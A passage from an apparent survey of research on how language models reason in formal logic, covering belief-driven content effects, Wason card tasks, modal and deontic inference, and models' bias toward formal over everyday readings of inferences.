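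Tang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the meanings of words instead of reasoning formally, but one of their own checks suggests a narrower reading. GPT-4 scored 90.0% on the family version with the rules and 90.4% with the rules deleted. It could use what it had learned in training about aunts and cousins, so the family version barely tested whether it could follow a rule. The gap between the two columns therefore largely reflects the difference between recalling familiar relationships and reasoning from stated rules.

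The comparison also changed the format along with the words. Tang and colleagues used whichever format worked better for each version, which was English for family words and logical notation for symbols. Results with family words were worse in logical notation than in English, so the gap would have been smaller if both versions had used logical notation.

A similar test used ProofWriter, a set of small invented rulebases with sentences like "The cow needs the bear". Common sense doesn't help with these problems, much as it doesn't help with the adjectives in SimpleLogic. When codes replaced the animals and their properties, ChatGPT's score went from 69.0% to 69.1% on one-step problems and from 51.4% to 52.8% on five-step problems. When prompted to think step by step, ChatGPT did clearly better on the coded version, scoring 38.6% on five-step problems against 30.9% with the original wording.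 So removing the meaning hurt ChatGPT only where it had been using the meaning to get the answer.

### When belief and logic disagree

Knowledge can also lead people to the wrong answer. If all students read and some readers are professors, most people see that it doesn't follow that some students are professors. But if the second premise is that some readers write essays, many people accept that some students write essays, although the argument has the same invalid form. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

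Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for the same bias in language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, and later extended the study to newer models and nearly 1,000 people. Both people and models did well on very easy inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and the content did not significantly affect their accuracy. On syllogisms (two-premise arguments like the one about professors), the people and all five models were more accurate when belief favoured the correct answer. The main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy a little but did not remove the bias.

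The models might have copied this habit from human mistakes in their training text. Or they might have developed it because most of what people write is believable, so expecting believable sentences helps to predict text. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found the effect in propositional logic too. They filled nine standard patterns of inference with statements that are true ("all Siamese are cats") or false ("all cats are Siamese"), and added five existing test sets. Eleven models, the newest being OpenAI's o3-mini, recognised 72% of valid arguments when the conclusion was true in the real world and 58% when it was false, although they were instructed to reason only from the premises.

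The gap varied widely between patterns. It was minimal for modus ponens but exceeded 30 points for disjunctive syllogism, the step that established cat fur in the detective story. Longer chains of inference did not widen the gap. When Joishy and colleagues had models state whether the conclusion was believable before reasoning about it, the average gap halved to 7 points. A change of prompt can't teach a model logic, so the models must already have had some ability they weren't using.

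A 2026 competition for language-processing systems penalised this bias directly. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its English task had 960 syllogisms, balanced so that believability gave no clue to validity, and the score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the size of the content effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that reduced each syllogism to its abstract structure before judging it, which substantially lowered the content effect. Here, removing the words helped, whereas in Tang and colleagues' family trees it hurt. The difference is that knowledge about families always supported the right answer, while the believability of the competition's conclusions was misleading half the time.

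### Changing the names or changing the logical words

The sentence "All people that admire someone furry are smart" has two kinds of vocabulary. "People", "admire", "furry" and "smart" are its subject matter, and we could replace them without changing the logic. "All" and "someone" express the logic. Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis (2024) changed one kind and then the other in *Transformer-based Language Models for Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCQ*.

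Poulis and colleagues generated 384,000 questions in stilted English using a decidable description logic, which is a fragment of first-order logic for describing categories and relations. Each question asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, on 70% of the questions. It scored 99.7% on unseen questions from the same generator.

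They then tested it on symbolic versions without further training. When they replaced only the subject-matter words with codes, so that "Anne" might become a3 and "smart" might become C2, it scored 95.3%. When they also replaced the logical words with technical terms, such as "if … then" with "is subsumed by", it scored 58.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The 95.3% is compatible with Tang and colleagues' results, although Poulis and colleagues present it as a contrast. DeBERTa had been trained on sentences about furry people who admire quiet people, which knowledge of the world could not help it judge. It had also been trained extensively. Its good score with codes is consistent with ChatGPT's results on ProofWriter.

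The 58.5% result shows a failure to generalise, but it doesn't show that DeBERTa had been relying on the meaning of "furry". Poulis and colleagues say the drop was expected because DeBERTa had not been trained on sentences with that structure.

GPT-4's results on 100 of these fully technical questions at each depth show how misleading a low score can be. Without worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 20%, well below chance. It got every question whose answer was "unknown" right, but at most 4% of those that took one to five steps, so it must have been answering "unknown" to almost everything. With nine worked examples, it averaged 65%.

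A smaller experiment changed just one logical symbol. *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities* (Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, 2025) asked models to prove two textbook theorems in a Hilbert system, with either the usual arrow or a spade (♠) for "if-then". The prompt gave the axioms in the same notation, so the spade was as well defined as the arrow. Claude 3 Opus got 86.7% of the steps right with the arrow and 72.0% with the spade when given only the axioms it needed. When it had to choose from all fourteen axioms, it got 66.7% and 33.3%. These figures are rough, since there were only three attempts per theorem and one person marked them, and the model dates from early 2024. The most likely reason for the drop is that Claude had seen many proofs with arrows and none with spades.

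### Wason's cards

The best-known content effect in people comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct choice is D and 7, since only a D paired with a number other than 3 could break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, far more people correctly pick beer and 16.

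Lampinen and colleagues also gave this task to their five models. Realistic rules helped three of them significantly and the other two marginally. The models generally did better than the human participants.

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They wrote 80 problems with arbitrary rules and 80 with deontic rules, which concern what people must or must not do (for example, a nurse must wear gloves if there is blood). They left out rules of permission, such as that a visitor *may* enter, because nobody can break such a rule and so there would be no card to turn over. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right cards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

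| Model | Deontic rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13 |

The first three, which are reasoning models, do best on both kinds of rule, but their gaps are as large as any in the table. On these figures, the content effect has not shrunk as models have improved.

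The errors behind the scores complicate this, because the models went wrong in different ways. On arbitrary rules, Gemma 3 27B made the classic human mistake. When the rule's second half contained no "not", it rarely picked the card that could break the rule (5% of the time). But gpt-oss-120b picked one of the two required cards every time and the other 95% of the time. It lost most of its points by turning over an extra card.

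Some of those extra cards are defensible. One rule said that if a card doesn't show a musical note, the other side has no word for a feeling. The cards showed a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the official answer is the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also turned over "Fast". This is a mistake only if every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, which Abe and colleagues don't state in their sample prompt. Taken literally, the "Fast" side doesn't show a musical note either, so the solver must check the back for a feeling word. Rules about nurses and gloves don't have this ambiguity. Part of the 30-point gap may therefore come from how the arbitrary problems were set up, and the real content effect in the best of these models may be smaller than it looks.

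### Stock sentences, stories and famous puzzles

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests changes of topic separately from changes of style. Each problem is a list of conditions of the form "either this or that", and the model must decide whether all of them can hold at once and, if so, how. A generator controls how many conditions there are and how they connect. The study tested seven open-weight models with 14 to 120 billion parameters.

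Six templates put the same problems into stock sentences about different topics, including teams, party guests, room lights and locked doors. Scores were similar across the templates and depended far more on the size of the problem. On one family of contradictory problems, gpt-oss-120b detected the contradiction 91.7% of the time with five conditions and 40.0% of the time with 100.

Then a language model rewrote each condition as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. An automatic check confirmed that 95.4% of the paragraphs conveyed the right condition at the first attempt, and most of the others were rewritten or replaced with stock sentences. Accuracy fell by about 25 points at comparable sizes, and detective stories, which tend to be indirect, were the hardest. Es-sebbani and colleagues report that models could recover the conditions when explicitly asked to. The models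 mainly had trouble finding the logical structure in the prose while also solving the problem.

Vocabulary can make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick out the negation of a logical formula from four options. The formulas used single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. On the most complicated formulas, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% with letters, 80% with film words and 62% with random strings. The paper describes letters as universally the best, but in its own results o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with film words, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with random strings as with letters. Letters and random strings are equally meaningless, so a lack of meaning can't explain why o1 did worse with the strings. Models often abbreviated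 the strings to single letters and made copying errors.

In the same paper, familiar wording did more harm than unfamiliar wording. A well-known puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving it takes some ingenuity. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and then all are maroon. They also wrote a version about football fans who switch teams, with the same easy logic.

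On 64 such sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 72% of the original puzzles, 55% of the trivial ones and 66% of the trivial ones in a new setting. For o3, the figures were 73%, 75% and 80%. All nine models solved more of the trivial puzzles in the new setting than with the familiar wording, although for o3 the difference was only about three puzzles. The models' written solutions often contained steps that belonged to the original puzzle.

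### From symbols to prose

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show directly whether the content effect has shrunk in those models. It probably has when symbols replace words. ChatGPT scored near chance in 2023, but by early 2026 the best models had almost mastered ProofGrid's basic symbolic proofs, which leaves little room for meaningful words to help. There is less reason to think that models have stopped performing worse when they must extract the logic from a story, because Es-sebbani and colleagues measured a large drop in reasoning models only months earlier.

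A content effect makes a model's score on symbolic problems an unreliable estimate of its score on the same logic in prose. The estimate could be too low, because the model may already know the answer to the prose version, or too high, because the prose may have a conclusion that is hard to believe or logic that is hard to find. GPT-4, for example, scored 68% to 71% on symbolic family trees but 90% on ordinary ones.

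Findings about what makes a problem harder have a better chance of carrying over, but each needs to be tested separately. Joishy and colleagues found much the same belief gap in short and long chains, so a study of how accuracy falls with proof depth might give similar results for believable and unbelievable statements. A ranking of inference rules by difficulty is less likely to carry over, because disbelief barely affects accuracy on modus ponens but greatly reduces it on disjunctive syllogism. Two rules that seem equally easy in symbols could differ widely in difficulty when the model thinks the conclusion is false.

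A content effect that is a mistake in formal logic may also be reasonable in another domain. In a logic test, a model should accept the conclusion that pigs can fly if the premises entail it, but a lawyer should doubt witnesses whose statements entail something so implausible. Training a model to ignore plausibility would raise its score on the syllogisms but might make it worse at weighing evidence.

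## Repeating a test in another formal system

Researchers can change a problem's rules as well as its wording, for example by running the same kind of test in arithmetic and in propositional logic, or under two readings of "must". A failure or a ranking of models that appears in several formal systems is less likely to result from the peculiarities of one system.

### One rule about ten people

There is a mathematical reason to expect some results to carry over. One example is the first-order rule "for all x and y, if x is y's parent, then y is x's child" in a world of ten people. If we substitute each person for x and each person for y, we get 10 × 10 = 100 rules without variables, such as "if Ann is Ben's parent, then Ben is Ann's child". (Ten of these are pointless because x and y are the same person.) Logicians call this grounding. The result is a problem in propositional logic, as it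 was for the police force of five.

The number of ground rules is the number of entities raised to the power of the number of variables in the rule. The rule about aunts, sisters and mothers has three variables, so it produces 1,000 ground rules for ten people and would produce 17,576 for each 26-person family tree in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

Grounding doesn't change which conclusions about those ten people follow, as long as the world contains nobody else. But the ground rules don't cover an eleventh person, and they aren't labeled as instances of a single rule. A reader has to find the relevant one among a hundred.

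Proofs can also become much longer in the new system. Counting shows that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. Propositional logic has no numbers to count with, so its version needs 110 simple statements such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7", 11 rules that put every pigeon in some hole, and 550 rules that each stop one pair of pigeons from sharing one hole. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, train language models on a harder version of this puzzle and point out that its proofs can be exponentially long. A problem can therefore be much harder for a model in one system than in another, even if the same conclusions follow in both.

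### Arithmetic first, then logic

Suau and colleagues had models disguise expressions as short stories for other models to decode, first in arithmetic and then in propositional logic. The arithmetic version used 2,450 expressions with two to eight operators. Each of the sixteen models wrote a story for every expression and read all the models' stories, including its own, with reasoning mode switched off.

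When a pair failed, the researchers checked whether any of the sixteen readers had recovered the expression from the story. If at least one had, they counted the story as faithful and attributed the failure to the reader; otherwise, they attributed it to the writer. Adding readers can therefore only lower the share of failures attributed to writers, so the 73.6% found with all sixteen is a minimum.

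The shape of an expression mattered as well as its size. Expressions that nest to the right, like A − (B − (C − D)), were harder than ones of the same size that nest to the left, like ((A − B) − C) − D, presumably because left-nested ones can be told in order in a story, as a running total.

The formulas in the logic version used "and", "or", "not", "if-then" and "exclusive or", and a reader's answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. One story for "if P and Q, then R" described a shutdown protocol that activates when a machine is running and its temperature passes a threshold. Fourteen models did both versions, and the table gives the percentage of expressions recovered by some of the pairs among them.

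| Writer | Reader | Arithmetic | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 91.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6 | 28.0 |
| Phi-4 | GPT-5 | 34.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5 | Phi-4 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked highest in both systems. The paper states that both the ranking and the pattern of faults replicated, but it gives no breakdown of faults for the logic experiment. The scores offer some indirect support for the claim about faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered twice as many formulas from GPT-5's stories as from its own, so much of the difficulty must lie in writing the stories.

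Phi-4 read well in arithmetic but very poorly in logic. Suau and colleagues suggest that its success in arithmetic came from skill with a particular format. Phi-4 was still the third-best writer of logic stories, so it is very unlikely to have misunderstood "and" and "or". The problem seems more likely to be how it wrote down its answers. Without Phi-4, the models' ranking as readers carries over from arithmetic to logic even better than their ranking as writers.

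To test skill transfer, the researchers also trained ten of the models on about 3,600 examples of invented assembly jobs, with operations such as "weld" and "polish" in place of plus and minus. Nine of the ten then wrote better arithmetic stories, gaining 3 to 17 points, compared with 31 to 55 points after training on arithmetic itself. In one sample, however, the trained Phi-4 no longer told a story but listed steps, starting with an instruction to add two quantities, so some of the transfer may be a change of style. The researchers did not test transfer between arithmetic and logic.

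### The same formula under different rules

The move from arithmetic to logic changed both the expressions and the rules. The problems in each of Andrieu and Sileo's modal pairs differ in only one stated rule, and that difference reverses the correct answer.

Many of their rules concern the frame, meaning the set of worlds and the relation between them. For example, the statement "if the signal must be active, then it must be the case that it must be active" can fail in a frame with three worlds in a row, where only a world itself and its immediate neighbours are possible from it. Suppose the signal is active in the first and second worlds but not in the third. Only the first and second worlds are possible from the first, so the signal must be active there. But the third world is possible from the second, so it is false in the second world that the signal must be active. Since the second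 world is possible from the first, the statement fails in the first world.

This frame satisfies the rule that the relation always runs both ways. Suppose the rule is instead that any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. The third world is then possible from the first, so the "if" part is no longer true at the first world and the counterexample fails. The statement is valid in every frame that satisfies this second rule.

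Other pairs differ in whether objects can appear or disappear between worlds. For example, "everything that exists here has been verified in every possible world" implies "everything in every possible world has been verified there" if no new objects can appear, but not if they can.

A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both halves correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that ignored the stated rule would score zero, because it would give the same answer twice. A model that used the rule but ignored the formula could score 50%. The table shows the percentage of the 160 core pairs that each model got right. The first five rows are for immediate yes-or-no answers.

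| Model | Rules about frames | Rules about objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning mode | 91.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

The two DeepSeek models did much worse than chance because they usually gave the same answer to both halves of a pair. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its score suggests. It failed to give two usable answers on over a quarter of the pairs, but got 89.7% of the rest right.

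When Andrieu and Sileo left out the frame rules, the models' answers fitted familiar modal systems, such as one in which whatever is necessary is also true. A model with such a default would look competent on a test that used the same system. But the defaults did not reliably predict which mistakes the models made once a rule was stated, so they explain the mistakes only in part.

Reasoning mode made far more difference than any other change. Both rows for DeepSeek V4 Flash in the table used the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna also improved with reasoning on, from 18% to 64% on a larger set of 400 frame problems. Changing the notation had less predictable effects. On 50 pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the properties of the frame, 6% when it spelled them out, and 44% when it used a formal language for theorem provers. The finding that models fail to follow stated rules therefore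 applies to models that answer immediately, and extending it to models that reason first would be a mistake.

### "If", "must" and "probably"

English has no stated rules of inference, and the rules of propositional logic are sometimes wrong for it. Under the truth-table definition of "if", adding a condition to p never makes a true "if p then q" false. But in English, "if the match is struck, it will light" doesn't entail "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that most of the 29 models they tested rejected this inference, as people do. Scoring the models by truth tables would have counted these correct answers as errors.

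On patterns that logicians agree about, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5% of the time without a chain of thought, and the weakest model did no better than guessing. Scores on this test also correlated with scores on popular general benchmarks. The models' answers to ordinary and nonsense versions of the same pattern correlated at 0.85. Kirkpatrick and Sterken later used a similar procedure for default reasoning and found an average correlation of 0.95 on their core patterns. In both studies, logical form seems to have determined most of the answers.

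That can itself cause mistakes. Disjunctive syllogism is valid for plain statements: Fido is inside or in the garden, he isn't in the garden, so he is inside. Now add "must":

1. Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden.
2. It is not the case that Fido must be in the garden.
3. Therefore, Fido is inside.

Someone who has no idea where Fido is can accept both premises without concluding that he is inside. If he isn't inside, the garden is the only place left, but he might be inside, so it isn't true that he must be in the garden. Many models nevertheless accepted the argument. They rejected it when the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden", although they agreed elsewhere that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent. Holliday and colleagues suspect that the models failed because they applied a rule that works in propositional logic wherever a sentence had the right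 shape.

Even modus ponens has an apparent counterexample of this sort. Suppose the Lakers are likely to win a basketball championship, the Warriors are their closest rivals, and the Celtics are far behind. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors probably won't win. It doesn't follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will, because the Warriors would be the likelier winners. The models that had done best on the other patterns all accepted this inference when they answered immediately. A chain of thought helped, but most of them still accepted it surprisingly often.

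Almost all the models also made the more obvious mistake of concluding that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 others, mostly open-weight but including GPT-5.4-mini, on 14,320 questions using the words "probably", "might" and "must". One fallacy in the test is to infer from "probably A" and "probably B" that A and B are probably both true. (Each ticket in a large lottery will probably lose, but it isn't probable that they all will.) Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was "yes" and its accuracy on those where it was "no". Only nine models scored above chance, because most strongly favoured one answer. Rewording a negated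 question, for instance from "is it incorrect that" to "is it not correct that", could change accuracy by up to 64 points.

A bias toward "yes" might explain some of the fallacies that Holliday and colleagues found, such as the one about the keys, but it can't explain the contradictory answers about Fido, since the same models answered "no" to an equivalent question.

"Must" and "may" can express obligation and permission as well as certainty and possibility, and several inference patterns are valid on both readings, so researchers can repeat a test with the logic almost unchanged. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested models on matching problems of both kinds. Psychologists often assume that people find rules of conduct easier to reason about, but which kind of problem the models did better on depended on the task.

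Ozeki and colleagues report that even the best models were inconsistent about whether obligation implies permission. The wording may be partly responsible. In one example, "you must take care of your health" is supposed to entail "you can choose to take care of your health", but "can choose to" suggests that you could also choose not to. Everyday usage departs from modal logic in other ways too. For example, people infer from "it might be raining or snowing" that it might be raining. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) classes this inference as formally invalid but intuitively acceptable.

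### Syllogisms with longer and shorter chains

Results can fail to carry over even within one simple logic. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini and a much smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, on extended syllogisms made of invented words. Given about 40 premises and a conclusion, each model had to pick out exactly the premises that prove it.

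The arguments come in seven types and contain chains such as "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d". One type is just a chain, which proves that all a are d. Another combines two chains with a "some are not" premise. In an example with the shortest possible chains, all violinists are musicians, all sopranos are singers, and some violinists are not singers, so some musicians are not sopranos.

The researchers trained some copies of each model without the five shortest chain lengths of each type, and other copies without the five longest. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini picked the right premises for short and long chains, depending on whether its training had included chains of those lengths.

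| Type of argument | Short, included | Short, left out | Long, included | Long, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 100 | 89 | 98 | 97 |
| Two chains and "some are not" | 91 | 20 | 54 | 52 |
| All seven types | 98 | 76 | 83 | 82 |

Leaving out long chains made almost no difference, but leaving out short ones hurt performance a lot. This is surprising, because a model that can find a long chain should easily find a short one. Performance fell partly because GPT-4o-mini often selected more premises than it needed. Accepting those answers would raise its overall score on the omitted short chains by 9 points. In other cases, it seemed to confuse one type of argument with another that has a similar conclusion, and it invented premises to fit.

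The models had a second task, finding a statement that could complete a proof by contradiction. In this task, GPT-4o-mini scored 96% on short chains of the "some are not" type when its training had included them and 90% when it had not. For FLAN-T5-base, leaving them out lowered the score from 98% to 23%. How well a type of inference generalises thus depends on the task and the model as well as on the logic.

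The effect of notation also varies between models. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, trained two sizes of Flan-T5 on the same logic problems in English and in various formal notations. On a test of just 61 problems, the small model scored 0.35 out of 1 in a notation built around plus and minus signs and 0.13 in English. The large model scored 0.46 in that notation and 0.69 in English. With a bigger training set, English was among the best formats for both models.

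### Deep problems and broad problems

The structure of a task may predict performance better than the logic it uses. Tong and colleagues tested this idea with PITA, a collection of over 23 million propositional statements with proofs or disproofs in the proof language Lean. They describe each family of statements by its depth (the number of steps needed to prove or disprove a statement, including wrong turns) and its breadth (the number of different statements of a given size).

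Two of their four families, unrestricted formulas and formulas whose only connective is "if-then", are broad and fairly shallow. The other two are narrow. One has long "or" statements, where the solver only has to check whether a given item is on the list, and the other has the pigeonhole puzzles, which are by far the deepest. The paper's title likens the broad families to a boule, a round loaf, and the narrow ones to a baguette.

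Tong and colleagues trained some models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to write out a proof and then a verdict, and others to give only the verdict. They trained the models on problems up to the median proof length and tested them on longer ones. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad problem families, but the models that answered directly did better on the narrow ones, by up to 50 points on the pigeonhole puzzles.

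This seems to conflict with the result for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which could hardly do modal logic until it reasoned first. But invalid arguments in the modal test have counterexamples with only two or three worlds, so they don't need long proofs, whereas the pigeonhole puzzles do. DeepSeek also wrote its own chain of thought, while the PITA models imitated proofs from a fixed search procedure. Many of their failures on the deep families came from not finishing the proof. Tong and colleagues therefore don't extend their results to models that learn their own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

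They then looked for the same reversal in a much simpler task. A one-layer network, trained only on pairs of symbols that were close together, had to judge whether one symbol leads to another through a chain of links. Breadth was the number of separate chains and depth was their length. As breadth increased, the network that answered directly got worse at distant pairs, with accuracy falling roughly as the inverse square of the number of chains, while the network that first listed the symbols in a chain stayed accurate. Greater depth favored the network that answered directly. Making it four times as wide let it learn chains about four times as long, compared with only about twice as long for the network that listed the symbols.

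The reversal appeared in both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. The PITA models often failed to finish their proofs. The small network always received a complete list, but it struggled with longer lists because the relevant symbol made up a smaller part of them. Since no single mechanism explains both results, they give only weak grounds for expecting the same reversal in a third domain.

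## Experiments with everyday and default reasoning

Someone chose the rules of each formal system above. In conversation, nobody states the rules, and people accept some inferences that are invalid in formal logic and reject some valid ones. A model that has learned formal logic well could therefore give answers that sound wrong to an ordinary speaker.

### Valid but odd, natural but invalid

In propositional logic, an if-then statement with a false first part is always true, which logicians call vacuous truth. This makes some arguments valid that few people would accept, such as "Two plus two isn't five, so if two plus two is five, a blue car is parked outside."

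In the original version of Ross's paradox, as *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) presents it, an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. In standard deontic logic, a modal logic of obligation and permission, "you must post it" means "you post it in every acceptable world". "You post it or burn it" is then also true in every acceptable world, so the obligation to post it or burn it follows. To most listeners, though, this conclusion sounds like permission to burn the letter.

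For permission, by contrast, people draw an inference that standard deontic logic doesn't support. Someone who hears "you may have cake or fruit" will infer that they may have cake, which linguists call a free choice inference. In standard deontic logic, "you may" means only that there is at least one acceptable world where you do. The premise is therefore true if you have fruit in one acceptable world, even if you have cake in none.

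Logicians can't fix this just by adding free choice as a rule. Standard deontic logic lets us go from "you may have cake" to "you may have cake or smash the plates", and free choice would then let us infer "you may smash the plates". *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that a logic must either restrict free choice or give it up. One restricted version lets us go from the "or" sentence to "you may have cake" only if nothing forbids cake.

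### Testing for a formalist bias

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, a 2026 paper by Kentaro Ozeki and colleagues at Keio University, tests whether models judge inferences by formal validity or by what people would accept in everyday reasoning. It uses ten patterns of inference with 20 problems each, and labels each pattern by both standards. For each problem, the models had to say whether one statement follows from another, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

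Four of the models were reasoning models and three were not. The non-reasoning models wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. The table shows each group's average alignment rate, the percentage of answers that matched the everyday label.

| Inference | Formally valid | Acceptable | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | yes | yes | 100 | 100 |
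| Modus tollens | yes | yes | 100 | 100 |
| Vacuous truth | yes | no | 1.3 | 40.0 |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | yes | no | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | no | yes | 36.3 | 80.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | no | yes | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | no | yes | 16.3 | 38.3 |
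| It might be raining, so it might not be | no | yes | 2.5 | 41.7 |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | no | no | 100 | 88.3 |
| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining | no | no | 100 | 90.0 |

The reasoning models made no errors when the two labels agreed. When the labels differed, the models mostly gave the logical answer, and on vacuous truth they almost never gave the everyday one. This is nearly the reverse of a content effect, in which the meaning of the statements distracts a reasoner from their form.

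To measure the preference, the Keio researchers used only the six patterns whose labels differ, which gives 120 problems. A model gets +1 for an answer that matches the formal label, −1 for one that matches the everyday label and 0 for "undetermined". Its formalist bias is the average:

formalist bias = (formal answers − everyday answers) / number of problems

A score of 1 means the model always follows logic, and −1 means it never does. The researchers then repeated the test with three added instructions. One told the model to use the everyday interpretation, another to use strict formal logic, and the third to decide whether the two standards differ and use the more appropriate one.

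| Model | No instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (reasoning) | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
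| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

The paper emphasises that instructions work better in one direction than the other. Most models gave almost perfectly formal answers when asked to, but none came close to −1, the everyday end of the scale, when asked for everyday judgments. The everyday instruction still shifted the reasoning models' scores by between 0.66 and 0.97, and Olmo Think ended up closer to everyday judgment than Olmo Instruct did. Much of the bias therefore seems to be a default interpretation of an ambiguous question, which a sentence or two of instruction can change. The gpt-oss models are the exception, since they still gave the formal answer about half the time when asked for the everyday one.

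The non-reasoning models are hard to judge by this score because the everyday answer is "yes" in four of the six patterns. A model that always answered "yes" would score −0.33, close to Llama's −0.41. Llama accepted 93% of the natural but invalid inferences, but also 75% of the valid but odd ones. It rejected most of the plain fallacies, so it wasn't answering "yes" indiscriminately, but a bias toward "yes" may explain some of its apparent sensitivity to everyday language.

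A sample answer from Qwen3 Instruct is another reason for caution. The question was whether "you ought to recycle the bottle" entails "you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home". The model's answer, "no", matched the everyday label, but its argument was muddled. It described the second statement as weaker than the first, which is a good reason to say that it follows, and then rejected the entailment partly because burning plastic at home is bad for the environment.

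### When siding with logic is a mistake

The basic prompt asked whether one statement "follows from" another. Logic textbooks use the same phrase, and by their standard "yes" is the correct answer to a problem about vacuous truth. It is hard to call that answer an error when the question doesn't say which standard applies. But an assistant would be wrong to apply the textbook standard to a sign saying "visitors may park here or across the road" and tell a visitor that it can't conclude that parking here is allowed. The experiment shows which standard models use when none is specified, but not how they would behave in a conversation where the context makes the standard obvious.

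The everyday labels are also open to doubt, because they come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics rather than from a survey. Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the problems, and annotators trained in logic picked the 20 that best represented each pattern. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the individual problems against people's judgments at scale. The label is probably right for free choice, but it is more doubtful for "you may take the train, so you may also not take it". A speaker can say "you may take the train, and in fact you must" without contradiction, so many people might answer that the conclusion is suggested but doesn't follow.

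The formal labels also depend on the choice of classical logic and its standard modal extensions. Relevance logic, for example, requires a connection between premises and conclusion, so it rejects vacuous truth. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes obligations in a logic programming language and argues that Ross's paradox doesn't arise there, because a programmer has no grounds for adding "or burn it" to a rule about mailing a letter. The models' bias is therefore towards one family of logics, the one that dominates textbooks.

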